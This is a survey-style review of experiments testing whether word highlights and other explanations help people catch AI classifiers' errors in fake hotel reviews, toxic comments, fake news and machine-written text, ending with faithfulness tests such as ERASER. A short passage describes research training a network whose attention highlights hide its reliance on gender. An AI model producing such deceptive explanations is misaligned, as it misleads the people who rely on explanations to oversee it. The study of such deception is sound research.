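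The evidence on confidence is harder to interpret. According to the paper's text, participants' confidence rose significantly more after seeing the advice when it came with highlights, and this increase partly explained the rise in RAIR. Yet the table of results lists an average increase of 0.19 points without highlights and only 0.06 with them, so either the text or the table must be wrong. In the statistical model that combines all these factors, the effect of highlights on RAIR is significant only at the looser 10% threshold.

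For RSR, an earlier pretest by the same team had shown signs that highlights made people abandon right answers more often, but the larger experiment did not confirm this. With samples of this size, an apparent effect on either ratio can show up in one experiment and not in the next.

### Highlights under pressure

The experiment in Haduong and Smith's *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* was close enough to serve as a partial replication. It used the same collection, a similar interface and participants from Prolific, and its classifier was also 86% accurate in general but right on half of the chosen reviews. Of the 302 participants, 99 saw only the label, 102 also saw LIME highlights, and 101 saw a short written reason from ChatGPT instead. Everyone judged 24 positive reviews, eight in each of three situations:

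- In the baseline situation, a correct answer earned a bonus of 50 cents.
- Under payment pressure, a wrong answer also cost 80 cents.
- Under time pressure, a correct answer earned the bonus only if it came within 30 seconds.

In the baseline situation, which most resembles the earlier experiment, people who saw highlights had a lower RAIR than people who saw only the label, the opposite of what Schemmer and colleagues had found. Under payment pressure, RAIR with highlights rose somewhat but did not exceed the baseline level for the label alone, and RSR stayed about the same. Under time pressure, both measures fell for people with highlights, so they corrected fewer of their own errors and gave up more of their right answers.

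Haduong and Smith think the highlights may have reduced trust in the advice because some of them made no sense. In one review, LIME marked the word "is" as a sign that the review was genuine, which would not help someone looking for spelling mistakes. When asked how they had decided, 24 participants mentioned grammar, typos or punctuation, and 23 mentioned how specific the review was.

This explanation is plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with the random heatmap of 2019, which made people follow the label more. Differences between the designs might account for this. Lai and Tan's readers saw the label and the highlights before answering, and the heatmap's shades of blue did not show which label a word favoured. Haduong and Smith's participants saw the highlights only after they had committed to an answer, and the colours showed them that "is" counted as evidence for "genuine". People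 may find it easier to dismiss a meaningless highlight when they can see what it is supposed to mean. No experiment on these reviews has tested that directly.

The decrease in RAIR may also be noise. Each participant saw only four reviews with correct advice in each situation and would have answered about half of them correctly before seeing the advice, which leaves about two reviews per person for calculating the ratio. In the study's regression analysis, the type of explanation did not significantly predict RAIR. It did predict RSR and overall accuracy, but the analysis uses a single coefficient for all three explanation groups, so it does not isolate the effect of highlights.

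The effects of pressure are somewhat clearer. When wrong answers cost money, people spent 40% longer on their first decision and 10% longer considering the advice, with little change in accuracy. When they had a limit of 30 seconds per review, they took about 20, and accuracy fell. Some said they had simply gone along with the AI in the timed reviews. People need time to look at highlights if they are to use them to check a prediction, and these participants didn't use all the time they had.

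Neither experiment shows conclusively whether highlights help people correct their errors in this task. The increase that Schemmer and colleagues found was borderline significant, and the closest attempt to replicate it had a result in the opposite direction. The measures are also new, and Raees and Papangelis note that there is still little research on their validity across domains.

The task itself may be part of the difficulty. To reject a wrong prediction because of its highlights, a reader has to know that the highlighted words are poor evidence. Few people know which words are typical of invented hotel reviews, and some of the real signs, such as frequent use of "my", look no more meaningful than chance patterns. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that most of their participants lacked the subject knowledge needed to tell good advice from bad.

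## Whether highlights exposed errors in toxicity and fake-news ratings, 2018–2026

Most people know more about insults than about fake hotel reviews, so if a classifier calls a comment toxic and highlights the word "morons", they can judge whether that is a good reason. In *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) tested whether such highlights help people catch a classifier's mistakes.

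A very accurate classifier, like the one in Lai and Tan's hotel experiment, is unsuitable for testing whether highlights expose errors, because readers can gain accuracy just by following it more often. Carton and colleagues argue for a stricter standard, under which highlights must lead people to overturn the model's mistakes more often than its correct predictions. An experiment can only detect this if it includes plenty of the model's mistakes.

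### A sample rich in mistakes

The comments came from a collection of about 100,000 from discussions of Wikipedia revisions. At least ten online workers had rated each comment on a five-point scale from "very toxic" to "very healthy". Participants predicted what share of raters would call a comment toxic, choosing between four bands: a small minority (under 25%), a minority (25–50%), a majority (50–75%) and a large majority (over 75%). Their answers could therefore be checked against the ratings, even though toxicity is a matter of opinion. The researchers preferred four bands to a plain yes or no because a harder task leaves more room for improvement.

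The researchers' classifier put 86% of comments in the right band, and about 90% of comments had a toxicity score below 0.5. A random set of 48 would therefore have contained about seven errors and five toxic comments. Instead, the researchers drew two sets of 48, each with 12 comments from every band. In each group of 12, the classifier had put six comments in the right band and six in the wrong one.

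Some of the apparent errors selected for the study may have come from an unusual group of raters and not from the classifier, because each comment had only about ten ratings. The researchers therefore had 54 new workers rate each set and used those ratings as the right answers. By this standard, the classifier was right on 37.5% of the comments instead of the intended 50%.

For the main experiment, in August 2018, Carton and colleagues recruited another 480 workers from Mechanical Turk and assigned 80 to each of six displays. Each worker judged 48 comments for $1.25 plus five cents per correct answer. The researchers told workers who would see predictions that the model was "not entirely reliable" and that they would have to decide how much to rely on it.

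### How the model chose its words

Like Lei and colleagues' model for beer reviews, the classifier selected words and then predicted the toxicity score from those words alone. Training favoured short selections but penalized selections that left recognizably toxic text unmarked, so that the model would mark every insult and not just the worst one.

Readers saw the offending words highlighted when the model predicted toxicity, but often saw no highlights when it predicted that a comment was harmless, because no words had to be marked and the shortest selection was empty. The model classified about half of the comments in the experiment as harmless.

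Carton and colleagues tested three kinds of highlight, all in red. The complete version highlighted everything the model had selected. The minimal version highlighted only the passage that gave the most accurate prediction by itself. The keyword version highlighted single words that a separate bag-of-words classifier had learned to treat as toxic, whatever the context. These keywords could conflict with the prediction readers saw, because that prediction came from a different model.

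### More missed toxicity, fewer false alarms

| What readers saw | Accuracy | Agreement | Missed toxicity | False alarms | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 54.4% | 43.2% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.2 |
| Complete highlights, no prediction | 51.4% | 43.6% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.8 |
| Prediction only | 52.5% | 53.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.9 |
| Prediction and complete highlights | 52.4% | 53.3% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 10.0 |
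| Prediction and minimal highlights | 52.6% | 51.9% | 35.7% | 11.6% | 10.7 |
| Prediction and keywords | 51.8% | 53.1% | 34.6% | 13.5% | 9.9 |
| Model alone | 37.5% | 100% | 39.6% | 22.9% | – |

In each row, missed toxicity and false alarms add up to the total share of wrong answers, apart from rounding. Missed toxicity therefore appears to count answers that were too low, and false alarms those that were too high. Answering "minority" when the right answer is "large majority" would count as missed toxicity, even though the reader didn't call the comment harmless. For readers who saw no prediction, agreement means only that they happened to choose the same band as the model.

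Showing the prediction raised agreement by 10.3 points, a highly significant increase. Accuracy did not improve, because readers did better where the model was right and worse where it was wrong. Adding complete highlights to the prediction changed accuracy by 0.1 points and agreement by 0.2 points. The researchers chose a sample size with an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in accuracy, so a large benefit is unlikely, though a small one could have gone undetected.

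Carton and colleagues write that readers were as likely to discard good advice as bad, but a literal reading of this claim doesn't fit their averages. The group that saw only the prediction had an accuracy of 52.5% and an agreement of 53.5%, which is possible only if readers followed at least 58% of right predictions and at most 51% of wrong ones. This gap is not evidence that they evaluated the advice. Readers who saw no prediction also matched the model more often when it was right, because they often knew the right answer themselves.

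Highlights changed the kind of mistake people made. When people saw no AI prediction, highlights raised missed toxicity from 27.6% to 35.3% and lowered false alarms from 17.9% to 13.3%. Both changes were statistically significant. When highlights accompanied a prediction, the errors shifted in the same direction, but the changes were not statistically significant.

Carton and colleagues suggest that readers concentrated on the highlighted words and overlooked toxicity elsewhere in the comment. They also found that highlights made readers less likely to accept a prediction that a comment was toxic and more likely to accept a prediction that it was harmless. A reader can look at a highlighted word and decide that it isn't so bad, but has nothing specific to dispute when no words are highlighted.

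The only clear benefit of highlights was speed. Readers took 10.2 seconds per comment without help and 11.9 seconds with a prediction, presumably because they had to reconcile it with their own opinion. Complete highlights brought the time back down to 10.0 seconds. This reduction remained significant when the researchers excluded 22 participants with unusually low accuracy, while the initial slowdown fell just short of significance. Saving two seconds per comment would help a moderation team with many comments to check. But Carton and colleagues suggest that leaving highlights out may be better when missing toxic comments has serious consequences and time is not short, because moderators then have to work through their disagreements with the model.

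Carton and colleagues think highlights didn't improve accuracy, even though readers could understand them, because readers could already find the offensive words. The hard part was predicting how many other people would take offence, and marking "morons" in red does not help much with that.

The three kinds of highlight gave similar results, even though the keywords came from a different classifier. If readers had used highlights to check how the model reached its prediction, the model's own highlights should have worked better. This evidence is weak, though, because about half of the comments had few or no highlights in any version, which would have made differences hard to detect.

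One weakness of the experiment is that, under the new ratings, unaided readers were 17 points more accurate than the model. Carton and colleagues argue that a person and a model have most to gain from working together when they are about equally accurate, so the experiment mainly tested whether people could resist poor advice. The high proportion of errors and toxic comments may also have made participants more sceptical than moderators normally are. Real moderators also have training, written rules and the rest of the conversation to go by.

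### What a misclassified comment looks like

The words that attribution methods pick out help explain the shift towards missed toxicity. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) trained RoBERTa, a neural language model, to detect toxic comments on news websites. It classified 94% of 4,000 test comments correctly, but it missed 120 of the 316 toxic ones and wrongly flagged 118 others.

Dhara and Sheth examined selected comments with two attribution methods. Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) divides the prediction among the words, using a credit-sharing rule from game theory. Integrated Gradients adds up the effect of small changes to the input along a path from a blank text to the actual one. When the model correctly flagged a comment, SHAP gave high scores to explicit insults such as "moron". On false alarms, the scores tended to centre on a single trigger, such as a swear word or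 a political term. One false alarm was a sarcastic remark about Hillary Clinton looking down on the "deplorable masses". On toxic comments the model missed, the scores were weak and spread over many words.

Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, give LIME scores for a comment that shows how much a single word can dominate. The writer complains that "bastard", once a perfectly good word, is no longer acceptable. These are the four largest weights:

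| Word | Weight | Label it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Bastard | 0.829 | Toxic |
| perfectly | 0.030 | Toxic |
| the | 0.021 | Non-toxic |
| Where | 0.020 | Toxic |

When a writer discusses the word "bastard" without calling anyone a bastard, highlighting the word lets readers easily find the reason for the toxicity score and reject it. Missed toxicity is harder to expose with highlights, because an insinuation may contain no offensive word to highlight. A written explanation can spell out the prejudice the insinuation implies.

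These examples fit the pattern of errors that Carton and colleagues found, but they don't show how often highlights help in practice. Dhara and Sheth had no human participants. Nimmo and colleagues studied whether age, personality and experience affected how 149 people used and understood explanations. All of them saw highlights, so the study cannot show whether people would have found fewer errors without highlights.

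### Keyword heatmaps and trust in a fake-news detector

A false headline can use the same words as a true one, so readers often need to know what happened, or who published the story, to tell them apart. In *Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection*, Mohseni, Yang and colleagues (2020) built a website where people reviewed headlines and related articles and had to choose 12 true stories to share. They could also report a story as fake or skip it. Half of the stories were fake, and the researchers arranged them so that the AI judged three out of four correctly.

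Participants clicked to see the AI's prediction. One group saw only the prediction and a confidence score. A second also saw a heatmap of keywords in the headline and articles, and a third saw how much each article and source had contributed, along with the most important sentences. A fourth saw all the explanations, and another group had no AI. After the researchers excluded people who had rushed or barely used the site, 201 participants remained across all the groups.

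Agreement with the AI was 51% in the group that saw only the heatmap, compared with about 70% in the other three groups that had AI help. With hotel reviews, by contrast, a heatmap raised agreement. A likely reason for the difference is that people have their own ideas about how to check a news story, and these don't include looking for certain words. In written answers, 63.5% of the heatmap group mentioned keywords when describing how the AI worked, compared with 17.9% of those who saw no explanation. Mohseni and colleagues say that participants lost trust when they realized the system was relying on keywords, and consider that loss of trust reasonable given the system's limitations.

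Trusting the system less may have been reasonable, but it is different from recognizing the system's errors. The AI was wrong on about a quarter of the stories, while the heatmap group failed to agree with it on about half. If the stories people shared or reported were typical of the whole set, the AI was right in at least half of the cases where the group failed to agree. Not all of these cases were deliberate rejections, because the measure counted agreement only when a participant had opened the prediction, and the heatmap group used the AI significantly less than the group with all the explanations.

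Participants with the heatmap also had trouble anticipating individual predictions. On the last few stories, they correctly guessed the AI's answer before seeing it 54.7% of the time, which is close to chance. The group with all the explanations was right 62.2% of the time. Neither group differed significantly from people who had seen only predictions. Evidently, knowing that a classifier depends on keywords doesn't tell people how the keywords in a particular story will affect its answer.

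Mohseni and colleagues tested how explanations affected sharing only in the group that saw all the explanations combined. True stories made up 75.1% of what this group shared, compared with 68.4% for people with no AI, a difference of borderline significance. The group's result did not differ significantly from that of people who saw only the prediction. The experiment shows that a heatmap can reduce reliance, but not that it improves decisions.

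### Highlights that people chose by hand

Automatic highlights may fail to help because they pick out poor evidence. Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection* by choosing the highlights themselves instead of using feature attribution. They marked passages relevant to whether a story was true in yellow and emotional language in cyan.

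In the study, 406 online workers and 27 journalists each judged eight news items with a simulated AI. One group saw only the AI's rating of how truthful the item was. Another also saw the highlights and a readability score, and a third saw a short written explanation in place of these. The AI was wrong on two items, one true and one fake, and the researchers chose clear-cut cases so that people would have a good chance of noticing the errors.

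Online workers' accuracy rose from 73% before they saw the AI's rating to 82% afterwards, higher than the AI's 75%. This is complementary performance, but it cannot be attributed to the highlights, because the figures combine all three groups. The AI's mistakes were on easy items, which must also have helped. Journalists were already 88% accurate and improved by only one point.

Highlights raised online workers' scores for trust, usefulness and understanding compared with the rating alone. The evidence on the workers' accuracy is less direct. Journalists were significantly more accurate than online workers in the groups with highlights, but not in the groups with written explanations. Schmitt and colleagues conclude that written explanations helped online workers the most, but warn that the explanations encouraged people to follow the AI when it was wrong. Each group had only eight to ten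 journalists, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that journalists and online workers were equally accurate. The highlights always came with a readability score, so the study can't isolate their effect.

### The same advice with and without SHAP highlights

Yao (2026) made a more direct comparison in a master's thesis, *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation*. Seventy people judged 25 short news items as true or fake, saw an AI's advice, and then gave a final answer. Yao chose the items so that the AI, a RoBERTa classifier, was wrong on ten. Each participant saw five items in each of five displays, including one with no AI. The highlights showed signed SHAP scores, with stronger shades for larger scores.

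| | Prediction only | Prediction and highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched right advice | 91.4% | 91.0% |
| Final answer matched wrong advice | 60.7% | 61.4% |
| Final accuracy | 70.6% | 70.0% |
| Average rise in confidence, on a 100-point scale | 5.1 | 8.1 |

Highlights made almost no difference to people's answers. After wrong advice, 86 of 140 final answers matched the AI's with highlights, and 85 of 140 did without them. When people's first answer conflicted with the advice, those with highlights switched to the AI's answer about 59% of the time when it was right and 46% when it was wrong, compared with about 60% and 45% without highlights (calculated from Yao's counts).

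These results don't support the increase in corrected errors that Schemmer and colleagues found with hotel reviews. But they can't rule out a moderate effect, because each participant saw only about two wrong predictions per display. In Yao's statistical model, the odds of ending up with a wrong AI answer were 1.04 times as high with highlights as without (interval 0.72 to 1.50).

Participants' first answers, given before they saw the AI's advice, were also more accurate than the AI's (74.4% vs. 60%). As in the toxicity experiment, they would have done better to ignore the advice. Final accuracy was 73.4% without the AI and lower in all four displays that included it.

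Yao also tried revealing the highlights three at a time, starting with the strongest. People then switched from a right answer to wrong advice on 31 of 140 occasions, compared with 46 when all the highlights appeared at once. The difference was not statistically clear, and it may have been due more to time than to the highlights themselves. People spent a median of 7.8 seconds on the advice when they had to reveal the highlights step by step, compared with 4.0 seconds when all the highlights appeared together.

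## Coloured words and short training for readers, 2019–2020

In the hotel collection, the word "Chicago" is strong evidence that a review is fake. Few readers would guess this, since all the reviews are of Chicago hotels. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) explains that people who imagine a stay tend to name the city, while real guests mention specific places. A reader who sees only a highlight on "Chicago" is unlikely to work this out.

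The puzzle comes from the kind of task. People label the pictures used to train an object recognizer, so the program learns to imitate human judgement and usually relies on features that people recognize. The hotel reviews' labels depend on each review's origin, so a classifier can pick up patterns that people don't know. Readers who understand such a pattern can also tell when it doesn't apply. In a review of a New York hotel, for example, "Chicago" might be a specific comparison with another city.

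Lai and colleagues therefore tested whether a short training session would help people use what the classifier had learned.

### Guidelines and selected examples

One tutorial listed six guidelines summarizing published findings about the reviews. According to the guidelines, deceptive reviews focus on things outside the hotel, such as a husband or a business trip, and contain more verbs and superlatives. Participants had to spend at least 30 seconds on the list.

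The other tutorials used ten reviews from the training data. Participants judged each review, then saw the right answer, the predicted label and the ten most important words in colour. Red words counted towards "deceptive" and green words towards "genuine", with darker shades for larger weights.

Lai and colleagues chose the ten reviews in three ways. One was at random. Another was SP-LIME, a method from Ribeiro and colleagues' LIME paper that tries to cover as many important words as possible. It first gives each word j an overall importance:

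Iⱼ = √(W₁ⱼ + W₂ⱼ + … + Wₙⱼ)

Here Wᵢⱼ is the word's importance in review i, or zero if the word isn't among that review's top ten. The program then looks for the ten reviews with the largest total:

total = u₁I₁ + u₂I₂ + … + u_dI_d

Here d is the number of words, and uⱼ is 1 if word j is highlighted in at least one chosen review and 0 otherwise. A second review that highlights "Chicago" therefore adds nothing for that word. Finding the best set would take too long, so the program repeatedly adds the review that raises the total most.

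The third way, spaced repetition, is based on research on memory. It uses the same total, but uⱼ is 1 only if the first and last reviews in which the word is highlighted are at least three places apart. "Chicago" would count if it were highlighted in the second and fifth reviews, but not if only in the second and fourth.

The classifier happened to be right about all the tutorial reviews, so participants got no practice in noticing its mistakes. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag later used selected examples in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* to try to teach people a classifier's weaknesses as well as its strengths.

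Before the main experiments, 16 engineering graduate students tried the tutorials while thinking aloud. All eight who saw guidelines remembered and used a couple of them. Of the 12 who saw selected examples, seven relied on memorizing or matching words. One recited, "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive". All 12 were confused about why the words indicated one label or the other, and made up reasons to help themselves remember.

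### Training without highlights

Lai and colleagues then ran three experiments, each with 480 Mechanical Turk workers in six groups of 80. They preregistered their hypotheses, recording them publicly in advance. Each worker judged 20 test reviews and earned $2.50 plus five cents per correct answer.

In the first experiment, five groups had a tutorial and a sixth had no training. The tutorials used one of the following: guidelines, random examples, SP-LIME examples, spaced repetition, or spaced repetition with guidelines. Nobody saw highlights or predicted labels on the test reviews, so participants could use only what they remembered.

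Accuracy after training was about 60%. All five trained groups did better than the untrained group, but the difference was statistically significant only for the groups given guidelines (p = 0.018) or random examples (p = 0.007). No tutorial was significantly better than any other, so the experiment does not show that selecting examples by elaborate rules works better than selecting them at random.

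Participants' opinions of the training matched its measured effects poorly. About 90% of those given both guidelines and examples called the training useful, though their improvement over the untrained group was only borderline significant (p = 0.10). Random examples had the clearest effect on accuracy, but participants were significantly less likely to call them useful than to call guidelines useful.

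This experiment is the paper's best evidence that people learned something from the classifier, because some of them applied what they had learned to new reviews without its help. But participants' accuracy remained far below the classifier's 86.3%, and only two of the 480 beat the classifier on their own 20 reviews.

### Signed and unsigned highlights after training

In the second experiment, everyone had the combined tutorial. The groups then received increasing amounts of help with the test reviews.

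| What trained readers saw | Result |
|---|---|
| Review only | About 60% accuracy |
| Unsigned highlights | No significant gain over the review only (p = 0.67) |
| Signed highlights | About 70%, significantly better than unsigned highlights (p < 0.001) |
| Signed highlights and predicted label | No significant gain over signed highlights |
| The same, with guidelines available | No significant gain over signed highlights |
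| The same, with a statement of 86% accuracy | No significant gain over signed highlights |

Highlighting the important words without showing which label each one favoured gave no detectable benefit, even though participants might have remembered the labels for many of them from the tutorial.

Signed highlights alone worked about as well as any combination that included the predicted label. By contrast, *Empowering Humans in Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, 2022) describes the label as crucial for accuracy in the 2019 experiment. Lai and colleagues conclude that training is useful mainly because it lets people do well with signed highlights alone, which leaves them more in control of the decision. Even the best group was not clearly more accurate than the best groups of 2019, which had only brief practice.

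### Highlights from a more accurate classifier

The third experiment compared the linear classifier with BERT, a neural network that labelled 90.9% of the test reviews correctly. Participants saw highlights but no predicted label. The highlights came from the linear classifier's weights, from LIME applied to BERT, or from BERT's attention weights. Researchers dispute whether attention shows what a network used. Half the groups first studied examples selected by spaced repetition.

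People were most accurate with the linear classifier's highlights, followed by LIME and then attention, and all these differences were significant (p < 0.001). The linear classifier was itself the less accurate of the two classifiers. Training also significantly improved people's accuracy, with averages reaching about 70%.

A likely reason is that a linear classifier colours words consistently. "Chicago" has the same weight and colour in every review, so readers can learn what the word indicates. LIME fits a new formula to each text, so a word's colour can change with its surroundings. Lai and colleagues also cite their earlier finding that linear classifiers tend to pick the same important words repeatedly, while deep networks pick more varied ones.

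The result for attention is harder to interpret because attention weights are never negative, so those highlights were unsigned, while the other two kinds were signed. Removing the sign had made a large difference in the second experiment, so the lack of signs may explain much of attention's poor result here.

### Whether the colours gave away the answer

Lai and Tan had avoided signed highlights in 2019 because the colours would reveal the predicted label. The example review in the 2020 paper shows how. It begins "You made Chicago a wonderful stay!", and the highlighted words are:

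- **Red (deceptive):** ask, back, be, chicago, i, my, will
- **Green (genuine):** on, that, very

A reader who counts seven red words and three green ones can infer that the classifier's label is "deceptive" without considering what the words mean. "Be" and "will" don't look like evidence for either label, so most readers could use them only by trusting the colours. Counting would not always work, because a few dark words, or the many unhighlighted ones, can outweigh several pale words. Lai and colleagues don't report how often the majority colour matched the predicted label.

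If it usually did, signed highlights almost showed readers the label. That would explain why they helped so much more than unsigned highlights, and why adding the label made no significant difference. It could also explain the linear classifier's advantage over BERT, since the linear classifier's label is calculated directly from the weights that determine the colours. LIME's ten words might be a less reliable guide to BERT's answer.

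Training may have helped in the third experiment because participants learned what fake reviews are like, or because they learned to read the colours. In the tutorials, text beside each review explained that the AI had predicted "deceptive" or "genuine" because of the red or green words.

Assuming the majority colour usually matched the classifier's label, readers cannot have copied it every time, because they would then have been about as accurate as the classifier. But people don't always copy an explicit label either. Readers who followed an inferred label on a random 78% of reviews would be about 70% accurate.

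In the second experiment, 26 of the 320 people (8.1%) in the four groups with signed highlights were more accurate than the classifier on the 20 reviews they judged, which they could not have achieved by copying it alone.

Some of these people could have beaten the classifier by luck. If readers who couldn't recognize errors all followed the classifier on 78% of reviews, about 2% of them would beat it over 20 reviews by chance. At any other rate, the figure would be at most about 6%, or 19 people. These figures are calculated from the classifier's average accuracy and are not Lai and colleagues' own. A few participants could therefore probably correct some of the classifier's errors. Three of the four groups also saw the predicted label, so the 8.1% can't be attributed to signed highlights alone.

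Participants in the second experiment also agreed with correct predictions significantly more often than with wrong ones. As in the toxicity experiment, this doesn't show that they evaluated the predictions, because they may have already known many of the answers.

Lai and colleagues did not test whether the colours taught people anything, either by removing them after a while and testing people on new reviews or by using reviews in which the majority colour contradicts the predicted label. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) measured how well 628 participants made decisions independently. Explanations that contrasted the AI's answer with a likely human misconception improved this skill more than explanations of the AI's answer alone. There is no comparable evidence that signed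 highlights on hotel reviews improve it.

### Colours for machine-written text

Colours can also help people judge a text when there is no predicted label for them to reveal. *GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) presents a tool that colours words by how predictable they are, to help people recognize machine-written text. These colours are not feature attribution, because they don't measure a word's influence on a classifier's answer.

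At each position in the text, a small version of the language model GPT-2 ranks all possible next words by probability. The tool then colours the word that actually appears:

| Rank of the word | Colour |
|---|---|
| 1–10 | Green |
| 11–100 | Yellow |
| 101–1,000 | Red |
| Above 1,000 | Purple |

Text generators tend to choose probable words because improbable ones can make the text incoherent. Machine-written text should therefore be mostly green and yellow, with less red and purple than human writing. In the researchers' samples, human texts used words from outside the top 100 about 2.4 times as often as generated texts.

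Thirty-five students in a language-processing course tested the tool. They judged five short texts without colours, had a brief tutorial, and then judged five more with colours. They had 90 seconds for each set. In each round, two texts came from a larger GPT-2 model, one from the Washington Post's news-writing program Heliograf, and two from the New York Times. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 72.3%.

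The design cannot show that the colours caused the whole improvement. Every student did the plain round first, so practice and the tutorial could also have helped, and no group did the second round without colours. Students also noticed other signs of machine writing, such as a text that kept repeating the name "Pérez" where a person would have written "he".

Counting colours is a sensible strategy with GLTR. A simple program that used only the share of words in each rank group had an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.63 for a program that used the words themselves. AUC is the probability of ranking a random machine-written text as more machine-like than a random human-written one. GLTR's users could treat the overall colour itself as evidence, whereas readers of hotel reviews were supposed to judge whether a classifier's evidence was good.

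The 2019 figures are weak evidence of how well people would do with GLTR on text from current models. *DeepTrust* (2022) reports that the tool works less well on text from models other than GPT-2 and BERT. More detailed prompts can also make text harder for people to detect. In Russian texts examined for *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), they lowered human detection from 100% to 86.5% for news articles and from 80% to 69% for academic summaries.

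GLTR's assumption that machine text is more predictable than human text still has some support. Many text generators make their output more predictable by discarding the least probable words before choosing each one. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) estimates that typical settings would exclude 8–18% of the words or word parts that human writers chose. Looser settings make machine text harder to detect, and a reader usually can't know which settings someone used.

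People can also improve without coloured words. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), 254 Czech speakers compared human texts with texts from GPT-4o, a much later model. Those who received immediate feedback became more accurate and better at judging how confident to be. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) found that these users detect AI-generated text accurately. Its participants marked clues themselves, much as annotators had earlier done with film reviews.

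Automatic detectors now score almost perfectly on some collections of scientific texts, but partly for the wrong reasons. In *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026) found that changing only the line breaks in machine-written abstracts reversed 20–27% of one public detector's correct decisions. Colouring a word would misrepresent a decision that depended on line breaks. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a tool that sorts whole sentences into four categories, from "highly likely human" to "highly likely machine generated".

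### Explaining the puzzling words

The students who tried the hotel tutorials had asked why words such as "Chicago" mattered. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is “Problems” Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, tested ways to explain such words in Amazon product reviews. In these reviews, "problems" is evidence of a positive opinion because satisfied customers write "no more problems", and "fit" is evidence of a negative one because people rarely mention fit unless the product doesn't fit.

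The same word can favour different labels for different products. In reviews of car products, "minutes" tends to be positive, as in "5 minutes to install". In reviews of pet supplies it tends to be negative, because customers complain about products that broke within minutes.

Qu and colleagues selected words that a linear classifier relied on but that were likely to puzzle readers. A language model estimated which opinion each word would suggest to people, and its estimates correlated closely with participants' judgements (0.91). Three hundred people took part in the main experiment, 50 in each of six groups. Each participant decided whether each of four puzzling words was positive or negative, listed situations in which a reviewer might use it that way, and said whether an AI should treat it as strong evidence.

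Participants without help chose the classifier's answer half the time, no better than guessing. The other groups saw one or two explanations: a pie chart of how many positive and negative reviews contained the word, 25 positive and 25 negative reviews, or common phrases containing the word. The table shows which explanations did significantly better than no help.

| What participants saw | Chose the right opinion | Also accepted the word as strong evidence | Listed valid situations |
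|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | No | Yes | Yes |
| Phrases | Yes | Borderline (p = 0.056) | Yes |
| Pie chart | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reviews and pie chart | Yes | Yes | No |
| Phrases and pie chart | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The pie chart persuaded people and showed them which opinion was more common, but it didn't make them better at explaining why. They also didn't find the system significantly more understandable, helpful or trustworthy. Combining phrases with the pie chart worked best, improving people's answers, explanations and ratings of the system. None of the explanations made people significantly more confident.

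The pie chart has the same weakness as the red and green words in the hotel reviews, since people could read the expected answer directly from it. This was less likely with phrases because participants saw examples for both opinions and had to decide which made more sense.

Qu and colleagues did not ask participants to judge whole reviews, so the study doesn't show whether explaining a puzzling word improves decisions. They also selected only words that helped the classifier, so "yes" was always the right answer when they asked whether the AI should rely on a word. The experiment could therefore show that explanations help people accept a good cue, but not whether they help people reject a bad one.

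## Faithful and convincing highlights, 2019–2024

The highlight on "Chicago" in the hotel reviews was faithful because the linear classifier used the word, but the word was not a plausible sign of a fake review. A highlight can also be plausible without being faithful. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained a network to tell physicians from surgeons by their biographies. The network used the person's gender, but its highlights left this out and favoured plausible words such as "medicine".

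Readers can judge for themselves whether a highlight is plausible. To find out whether it is faithful, researchers have to test the model.

### Two deletion tests

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) combined seven text collections in which people had marked the evidence for each label, and proposed two tests of faithfulness. Both tests compare the model's prediction on the original text with its prediction on an altered copy. Zaidan and colleagues had made a similar comparison when they trained a classifier on annotators' marks.

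comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the marked words)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(marked words alone)

Here p is the probability of the label that the model predicted for the full text. If the marked words were responsible for the prediction, removing them should lower p a lot, and keeping only them should lower it very little. A faithful highlight should therefore have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, although the name "sufficiency" suggests that higher is better.

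The following probabilities of "negative" are invented.

| Text | Marked words | Full text | Marked words removed | Marked words only | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dull and tedious film | dull | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| A dull and tedious film | dull, tedious | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.45 | −0.01 |
| The film is not good | not | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.35 |

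A highlight can pass one test and fail the other. "Dull" alone is nearly enough for the prediction, but removing it changes little because "tedious" is still there. A model may therefore have used a word even if removing it has almost no effect. In the last row, removing "not" reverses the prediction, but "not" alone is weak evidence of a bad review.

Most attribution methods score every word, so someone has to decide how many words count as marked. DeYoung and colleagues took the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averaged the results. They compared three methods on the same network, which combined BERT with a recurrent layer. These are the figures for film reviews:

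| How words got their scores | Match with human marks | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

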